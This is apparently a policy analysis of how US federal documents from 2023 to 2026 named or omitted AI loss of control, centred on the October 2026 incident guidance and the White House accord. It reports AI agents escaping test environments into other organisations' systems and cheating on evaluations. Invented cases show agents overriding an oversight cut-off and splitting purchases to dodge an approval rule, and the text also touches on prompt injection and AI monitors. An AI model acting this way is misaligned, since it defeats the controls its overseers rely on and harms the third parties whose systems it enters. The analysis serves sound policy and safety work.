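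NSPM-11 is weaker on what to do when control fails. It defines "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance or with lost or leaked data, whether the cause is a malfunction or an attack. An agent that did its assigned job perfectly but also gave itself extra permissions would not clearly fit this definition, because its performance would not have degraded and no data would have been lost or leaked. The memorandum told agencies to prioritise research on controllability, subject to funding, and to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, by 3 October.

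### The summer's escapes from test environments

Between the June documents and the September accord, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic reported such incidents first, and Meta had done so by 6 August. Anthropic disclosed another incident in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that by the end of that month Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models accessed third parties' systems without authorisation.

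By 16 October, the list also included Google. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred over the summer. Nobody can confirm that estimate, and its vagueness is a sign of poor monitoring. Earlier in October, METR president Chris Painter had told Congress that frontier companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor the models they were testing, because the tests produced too much data for people to read.

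Earlier evidence on control came mostly from staged experiments, such as Scheurer and colleagues' stock-trading test of GPT-4. In the summer's cases, the agents reached real organisations that had not agreed to take part in any test. The cases show that agents could get past limits their developers relied on, but they don't show that the agents were impossible to stop.

The escapes directly prompted the October guidance, but NIST was working on AI incidents before most of the public had heard of such incidents. It held a workshop on 14 May with more than 400 participants, in response to the Action Plan's instruction on incident response. NIST published the findings on 2 November and listed future work, including updating its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying how developers, deployers and users should share responsibility. The escapes probably made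 this work more urgent and shifted its focus towards agents that act without instructions.

### The White House accord and the new name for AI

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, four of which had also signed the voluntary commitments of July 2023. Mascellino describes four layers of checks that a company training and deploying frontier models should set up:

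1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from everyone involved.

The first layer is the most relevant to loss of control. A company that monitors alignment has to examine what its models tend to do as well as what they can do, and the Biden administration's model tests mostly did not cover these tendencies. The accord's examples of risk are still cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.

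The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies also promised to work to ensure that their AI does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is plainly a response to the summer's escapes, but the phrase does not specify whose intention matters. If a criminal gets a model to break into a bank, the criminal intends the break-in but the model's developer does not.

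Under the accord, the people doing the checking report to the company's board, not to a government agency. A good argument for this is that a developer has the records of what its agents did and can act on them at once, but nobody outside the company can make it act. Basu summed up the President's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

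President Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection". The Straits Times reports that he also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who would sit on it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken about a week before the signing, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development.

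On the same day, he signed the order that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of a new era. CAISI soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center.

The change is awkward in AI safety, where "superintelligence" normally means AI far more capable than people. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) had to explain in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that the accord's title refers to AI in general. An ordinary office agent can cause an "SI control incident", although the term suggests the escape of a superhuman machine. A search of federal documents for "AI" will now also miss most of what agencies have published since September.

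### Ten voluntary practices

On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and personnel readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
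| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

All ten are voluntary, including the notice to the government. If a company's agent breaks into a hospital's network, the guidance does not require the company to tell federal officials, though data breach laws may still apply.

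The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that the practices matter especially for unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Developers often remove safeguards during testing to see a model's full abilities, so a model may be least restrained before release.

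Much of the advice is ordinary computer security applied to an AI agent that has access to a company's systems. Companies should give an agent only the access its task requires, send any network traffic through a monitored gateway, and run each test on a machine that they then discard. They should also be able to stop an agent quickly.

Other advice would make little sense for ordinary software. The agencies recommend limiting communication between agents so that agents cannot coordinate without permission. They also tell companies to pay particular attention to ways an agent might copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. Companies agreed in July 2023 to test for this risk of self-replication, and the agencies now advise guarding against it in daily work.

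The 2026 guidance also says companies should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which treats the agent itself as a possible source of a break-in. In July 2024, NIST had reworded MIRI's proposal on this danger to address weaknesses in the system instead.

Johnson reports that the agencies did not want companies to rely solely on AI to supervise AI, and that they advised senior executives to hear the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. Security experts told him that people, technical controls and AI monitors work best together. This advice is sensible, but it will be hard to follow if Painter is right about the volume of data. People can read only a small sample of what thousands of agents do in a day, so an AI system will usually have to choose the sample.

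The guidance also recommends independent external auditors, as the accord does. Johnson notes that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could hire established security firms. Those firms know how to investigate a break-in, but they may know less about why a model attempted one.

### What counts as an SI control incident

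NIST, NSA and CISA define an SI control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An incident can happen while a company is developing, testing or using the agent, even if it affects no one outside the company.

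"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, which excludes actions that result from prompt injection or a planted backdoor.

A footnote narrows the exclusion by saying that such actions are not "the primary cause" of a control incident, which leaves room for mixed cases. If an attacker tricks an agent into copying one file, and the agent then disables the company's alarms on its own, the second action could still count. A hidden fault that nobody planted could also count. For example, a model might learn during training to ignore its limits on a certain kind of task, and that would be an uninstructed action because no person intended it.

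The definition is harder to apply to careless users. Suppose an employee with no bad intentions asks a company's agent to do something that company policy forbids. The employee is not an adversary, and may not be the "operator" either, if that word means the company that runs the agent. Under a literal reading, the agent's action would then be uninstructed even though the employee asked for it. The drafters probably did not mean this, but the definition doesn't rule it out.

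The exclusion makes sense for research, because hijacking and unprompted misbehavior have different causes and need different remedies. It is less useful in the first hours of an emergency. A company that finds its agent sending files to an unfamiliar address has to stop it before anyone can know whether an attacker was responsible. Staff may need days with the agent's records to classify the event, and if the records are poor, they may never be sure.

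The agencies also defined a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent tries to reach a forbidden website and the firewall blocks it, that is a near-miss because the company's limits have held. It would also be a near-miss if staff accidentally left a test computer connected to the internet, even if the agent never detected the connection. Companies that record near-misses can find weak points before an agent gets through them.

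### How it differs from a cybersecurity incident

According to NIST, NSA and CISA, a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. An existing federal statute defines a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system, or that violates security policies or the law.

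An agent that breaks into another company's server without instructions causes a control incident for its operator and a cybersecurity incident for the other company. An agent can also exceed its limits without attacking any computer. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders and making payments, all without authorisation.

The October definition is broader than CAISI's January request for information, which covered misaligned behaviour only as a threat to computer security. By October, a federal example of a control problem could be an agent that bought the wrong company's shares.

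The two definitions also differ on close calls. The statute counts an *imminent* threat as a cybersecurity incident, while the October guidance classifies it separately, as a near-miss. A company that used both definitions could record the same blocked attack as an incident under one and a near-miss under the other.

### Three invented cases

A research company has an agent train a small model overnight. Staff have set the agent's session to end at midnight so that someone can inspect the work before it continues. The agent moves the cut-off to six in the morning, finishes the job and mentions the change in its report. If the change is significant, this is an SI control incident, because the agent overrode a measure meant to ensure human oversight without being told to. The agent's honesty and the quality of the finished model don't affect the classification.

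A travel agency's AI agent reads a hotel's web page that contains a hidden command, obeys it, and sends customers' passport scans to an outside address. The harm is much worse than in the first case, but this is a cybersecurity incident, not a control incident under the guidance, because an adversary directed the action. The travel agency would need to tell its customers.

Suppose a university lets an agent order laboratory supplies but requires a person to approve any purchase over $500. To buy a $2,000 piece of equipment that comes in five parts, the agent places five orders of $400 each, and nobody is asked to approve them. The agent has followed the letter of the rule but defeated its purpose, and the October definition covers "implicit" policies as well as explicit ones. This is probably a control incident too, although no computer system was attacked. It is uncertain because $2,000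 may not be "significant".

The agencies did not define "significant". They advised companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, and listed a common scoring system as future work. Until one exists, two companies could see the same behaviour and report very different numbers of incidents. A company will look safer if it sets a higher threshold for reporting, which is a poor incentive in a voluntary system.

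### Comparison with the wording of 2023

The third criterion in Executive Order 14110 specified "deception or obfuscation", but the October definition requires neither deception nor intent. The overnight agent that announced its new cut-off time fits the 2026 definition, though it would not have met the 2023 criterion.

A press release from the NSA (2026), dated 20 October, describes control incidents more loosely than the guidance does. It refers to significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". A hijacked agent would fit that description, since its user did not intend what it did, but an agent that misbehaved only inside a test environment might not. The release's examples all concern network security, such as moving sensitive data or breaking into systems.

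| Text | What it describes | Must the AI deceive? | Whose limits or wishes count | Does hijacking count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third criterion, 2023 | An ability of a model | Yes, or obscure its actions | Unspecified humans | Unclear |
| Accord, September 2026 | Conduct that companies should prevent | No | Not stated | Unclear |
| Guidance, October 2026 | An event | No | The operator's | No |
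| NSA press release, October 2026 | An event | No | The user's | Apparently |

The guidance is more reliable than the press release, which only announces it, because all three agencies wrote the guidance. Dropping deception from the definition was an improvement, since investigators can usually establish what an agent did and what its operator had allowed, but would struggle to prove that the agent meant to mislead anyone. A company can check its records against the 2026 wording, whereas nobody knew how to test for the ability described in 2023.

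An SI control incident differs from loss of control, however. An event can count even if people have no difficulty stopping the agent. If staff noticed the five orders for laboratory equipment, cancelled them and switched off the agent within a minute, the event would still count. The definition also leaves out some serious forms of loss of control, including deliberate release by a saboteur and the gradual, "passive" kind.

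The legal position has also changed. The 2023 criterion was part of a mandatory reporting scheme, though one that barely covered deception. Companies do not have to follow the 2026 definition.

### CAISSI's mandate and independence

CAISSI helped write the guidance, but its published mandate does not mention control incidents. In late November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the example risks, the same three Lutnick named in June 2025.

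The wording still allows for other "demonstrable" risks. The case for including loss of control among them is stronger than in 2025, because agents have now broken into real companies' systems without being instructed to.

In November, people were asking whether CAISSI is independent enough to judge American AI companies and why it has said so little in public. Its mandate gives some grounds for doubting its independence. The centre is supposed to find faults in American models, but it also has to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help secure American dominance of international standards. It gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

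CAISSI also has less authority over frontier models than its name suggests. Executive Order 14409 does not mention it and gives the decision on covered models to the Director of the NSA. In early October, the President announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. If intelligence officials take the lead on frontier models, more of the government's findings are likely to be secret.

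The centre's silence also has an older cause. NIST's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, as the Congressional Research Service observed. In late November, the research post and the news item on the centre's main page both predated the October guidance. One was about agents that cheat on evaluations, and the other was an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. The page featured no assessment of an American model, although at least four American companies had reported escapes that summer. A web page is weak evidence of what an organisation is doing, however, and some of the work may be classified.

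## Why the language changed

The table gives short answers to the four questions for the main federal documents, in order.

| Document | Does it name loss of control? | In what words? | Duty or test attached | Reason for including or omitting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | In part | "self-replicate" | A promise to red-team | None |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Yes | "evasion of human control or oversight" | None of its own; reports covered any self-replication tests | An example of serious risk |
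| Generative AI Profile, July 2024 | No | NIST cut the draft's words on deception | None; general advice on deactivation | Excludes speculative risks |
| NTIA report, July 2024 | Yes, in a footnote | "as-yet speculative risk" | None | Agents were too weak |
| Misuse guidelines, July 2024 and January 2025 | Only by quoting the order | The order's | None | Covers deliberate misuse only |
| Proposed reporting rule, September 2024 | Yes, in a definition | The order's | None of its own; computing power triggered reports | None |
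| NSM-25, October 2024 | Indirectly | "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" | Voluntary tests by AISI | Possible threat to national security |
| Executive Orders 14148 and 14179, January 2025 | No | None | None; the first ended the 2023 order | None |
| CAISI mandate, June 2025 | No | None | None | Focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Indirectly | Research on "control" | Research with no deadline | Unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence |
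| CAISI request on agents, January 2026 | In part | "misaligned objectives" | None; questions to the public | Insecure agents slow adoption |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | No | None | None | Covers cyber capabilities |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | As a requirement | "steerable, and controllable" | Binds national security agencies | Dependable AI for national security |
| White House accord, September 2026 | In part | "unintended" hacking or access | Company promises | Followed the summer's escapes |
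| Incident guidance, October 2026 | Yes | "significant uninstructed actions" | Ten voluntary practices | Agents act on their own and can hack |

Over these three years, the wording changed much more than the duties on companies did. None of these documents required a developer to test whether its model would evade human control. Four explanations for the changes in wording are party politics, the state of the evidence, how the government divides its work, and the possibility that officials changed their words more than their activities.

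### Party politics

The changes don't consistently follow party lines. President Trump's revocation of the order that contained the third criterion, in January 2025, fits a pattern in which Democratic administrations name loss of control and Republican ones leave it out. But in July 2024, agencies under President Biden called the danger speculative or left it out of their guidance, and in October 2026, agencies under President Trump published the most precise federal definition so far.

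A defender of this explanation could say that only White House documents count as evidence, because agency staff write the technical guidance. Biden's White House named evasion of control as a danger in 2023 and ordered tests of autonomy in 2024. Trump's White House included neither evasion of control nor autonomy among the dangers it listed for testing in 2025.

This version is stronger, but the Trump administration's own position also changed. In an AI strategy memo issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Five months later, NSPM-11 required the department to use AI that people can steer and control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes NSPM-11's demand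 for rigorous testing as a departure from earlier guidance.

Proposals in Congress are a further test, because members aren't bound by an agency's remit or a President's instructions. In April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King proposed a licensing scheme for the most advanced models. The text, in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), is much stricter than Biden's order. It would require developers to notify an oversight body before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to get a licence before releasing it.

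The licensing evaluation "would only consider" safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The senators borrowed the order's computing threshold but not its third criterion. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, Romney and King both describe the problem as bad actors misusing AI.

MIRI (2024) welcomed the proposal but asked the senators to require evaluations of "model autonomy", meaning harmful behaviour that comes from the model itself. It wanted these evaluations during training as well as before release, since a model could do harm while its developer was still testing it. That was good advice, because the agents that escaped in summer 2026 did so during tests, when a licence for release would not yet have applied.

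Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal took the opposite approach in September 2025, two months after the Action Plan. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), lists seven kinds of "loss-of-control scenario", including changing safety constraints without authorisation, pursuing goals that people did not intend, and subverting shutdown mechanisms. It separately defines "scheming behavior", which covers a system deceiving its designers or operators, for instance by hiding what it can do. Even an attempt would count as an "adverse AI incident".

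The bill would also impose a duty based on these words, which no executive document has done. Developers of systems above 10²⁶ operations would have to join an Energy Department programme that estimates how likely each system is to cause such incidents, and hand over code, training data or model weights if the department needed them. A company that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

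Congress enacted a milder provision that December. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the section of the annual defence authorisation act that created a committee of senior Pentagon officials. The committee must plan for systems that approach artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental work. Its tasks include assessing "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence".

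On 13 October 2026, three days before the incident guidance came out, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to two senior officials about AI agents. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they wanted standards to stop agents from escaping test environments or exceeding their permissions. They also wanted federal laboratories to test models for escape techniques and other autonomous rule-breaking, as well as for cyber, biological and chemical threats.

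The framework, the bill and the letter all had sponsors from both parties, whether or not they covered loss of control. Party still has some influence. In November 2026, House members founded an AI safety caucus whose announcement mentions "loss of control over advanced systems". Seven of its 26 founders (27 per cent) are Republicans, although Republicans won a majority in the House in 2024 (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

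Party politics explains the Trump White House's actions better than its choice of which risks to name. The White House ended a mandatory reporting scheme and has since relied mostly on voluntary arrangements with developers. Even so, a Republican senator co-wrote the most demanding of these proposals.

### Evidence

If agencies base their guidance on demonstrated risks, loss of control should enter it after good evidence of it appears. The July 2024 documents fit this explanation well. NIST limited its Profile to risks with an evidence base, and NTIA set loss of control aside because agents couldn't yet do complex tasks on their own. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA wrote that these incidents raised new problems mainly because of agents' autonomy and "advanced cyber capabilities".

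The strongest objection to thin evidence as the reason for leaving out loss of control is that officials listed CBRN weapons on limited evidence too. Scharre, in his notes for CNAS, called all three dangers in the order somewhat speculative, and Davis Wright Tremaine points out that NIST acknowledged much of the relevant information on CBRN weapons was already public.

A defender could reply that officials needed to know how bad a harm would be as well as whether AI made it more likely:

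added expected harm = increase in probability × size of the harm

If an AI model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by 1 in 100,000, the expected toll rises by 10 deaths a year. Officials could dispute the 1 in 100,000, but they knew from history that disease can kill millions. For loss of control, they had no reliable figure for the probability or the harm. This difference is a reasonable defence of the officials' priorities, but the rule NIST gave was about evidence, not expected harm.

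Acting on a risk also required more evidence than naming it. NTIA discussed CBRN weapons at length but found too little evidence about the added risk of open weights to justify restricting them.

Another reply is that nobody had agreed what would count as evidence of loss of control. Stix and colleagues warn that without a clear definition, people may "cry wolf" over minor events, which would encourage sceptics to dismiss the danger as speculative. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has this weakness because its definition is very broad.

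The change began before an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. By then, CAISI had asked the public about misaligned agents, NIST had held its incident workshop, and the White House had required controllable systems. Experiments may explain these earlier steps, since researchers had seen models deceive people in staged tests and CAISI had caught agents cheating on its own evaluations. The escapes that summer then made the subject urgent.

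A more serious difficulty is that incidents become evidence only if someone notices them. Cantwell and Rounds wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*. The figure includes bypassed safeguards and other unexpected actions, so it isn't a count of break-ins. But Johnson reports that such incidents may have gone on for months without OpenAI's staff noticing. Before the summer, officials may have lacked evidence partly because companies were monitoring their agents badly.

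Agencies also depend on companies for access, so an agency that waits for proof will often need a developer to find it and agree to share it. METR's president told Congress that his organisation investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. Nondisclosure agreements let METR's researchers publish some findings, including those on potentially catastrophic risks, but restrict what else they can discuss.

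### Which agencies had the expertise

Officials tend to assign work to agencies that already know how to do it. If that explains the changes, we would expect the guidance to set tests and deadlines for dangers that an agency has experience handling, and to mention other dangers briefly or not at all.

NSM-25 fits this explanation closely. In it, the White House told the Energy Department to use restricted weapons data and classified threat information to build its tests of AI models for nuclear risks. No agency had comparable material on AI systems that evade human control.

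The senators did the same in their 2024 framework. They suggested staffing the oversight body with experts borrowed from agencies that handled biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, the same four subjects that the evaluation would cover. They also recognised the drawback, since they listed a new agency as an option because AI posed "novel risks that do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions". To address this, they proposed that the oversight body study new risks and report to Congress.

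In another case, Lawfare reports, the defence act for fiscal 2026 assigned an existing NSA centre to write guidance to protect advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The act gave the question of whether people can override AI to the new steering committee, which has no dedicated staff or budget and closes at the end of 2027. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that the committee may meet only three or four times before its report is due. The law required the Pentagon to set it up by 1 April 2026, but they found no public sign of it by 30 June. The Pentagon did not have to announce the committee, so it may have been meeting anyway.

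Executive Order 14110 counts against this explanation, because it named the evasion of human control when no agency was responsible for it. A defender of the explanation could reply that naming a danger in a definition is easy, and that the order gave no agency a task on evasion comparable to its tasks on weapons and cyberattacks.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is harder to explain because it would assign work on loss of control to the Energy Department, which has no special history with deceptive AI. But the department has national laboratories and long experience with classified information, and the 2024 framework had already suggested it as a possible regulator for those reasons. Legislators may have chosen it for its facilities because no agency had expertise in the subject.

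The best objection is that AISI was responsible for testing autonomy from October 2024, yet the subject disappeared from its published mandate eight months later. Having an agency in charge was evidently not enough. AISI was small and new, and it worked through voluntary agreements, so it was much less able than the NSA to defend its work.

The October 2026 guidance fits the explanation well. After agents had broken into other organisations' servers, loss of control looked much more like a problem computer security agencies already handled. NIST, NSA and CISA based their advice on existing security practice and marked most of the early recommendations with codes from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. For example, the advice to limit an agent's access has the code PR.AA-05. The advice to give agents clear instructions about a task's limits has no code, presumably because ordinary software doesn't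 need such instructions.

The escapes help explain why three agencies wrote about control in autumn 2026, and the agencies' expertise helps explain why the guidance reads like a computer security manual. Its definition of an SI control incident also covers unauthorised payments and physical machinery, but no financial or industrial safety regulator co-wrote the guidance.

### How much the work itself changed

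Officials may also have changed their wording more than their work. If so, tests and research related to control probably continued under other headings, especially "security".

Some of this work continued. CAISI kept AISI's agreements with developers and went on testing how well agents could hack. The control research that the Action Plan called for also went ahead, and by 2026 it was aimed more directly at preventing loss of control than any of AISI's 2024 tests.

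Security work can also reduce the danger directly. MIRI told the senators in 2024 that measures to prevent theft of a model's weights would probably help defend against risks from the model's own autonomy, at least at first.

A misuse test cannot easily replace an autonomy test. MIRI observed that a misuse test has to show what a person can get a model to do, while an autonomy test has to cover everything the model could do. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, for example, could not replace an autonomy test.

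The Congressional Research Service saw more than a change in wording. In July 2026, it wrote that Executive Order 14409 continued "an apparent shift in focus from AI safety" under Biden's order to AI security. It gave aligning AI with human values as an example of safety, and protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks as an example of security. On that reading, officials had moved from treating the AI system as a possible source of danger to treating it as something to defend.

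This describes Executive Order 14409 fairly well, but it gives too much credit to Biden's order, whose work on extreme risks also focused mostly on weapons and cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service also found a good deal of continuity, noting that some tasks in the 2026 order resembled those in Biden's and that the government still relied mainly on voluntary evaluations, partnerships with companies and powers that agencies already had.

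The contrast between safety and security became less useful three months later, when the October guidance, though labelled "Joint Cybersecurity Information", treated the AI agent itself as the source of danger.

The January 2025 revocation is stronger evidence that the substance changed, because it ended an instruction to collect mandatory reports from developers. Officials lost a regular way to ask developers about their most powerful models, although defenders of the revocation can reply that the reports barely covered deception.

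Outsiders may not be able to tell how much testing continued. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Johnson reports that the administration has since announced a testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies but has not released it. The Pentagon committee's findings should be easier to obtain, because the defence act requires an unclassified report by 31 January 2027 and directs the department to make it public.
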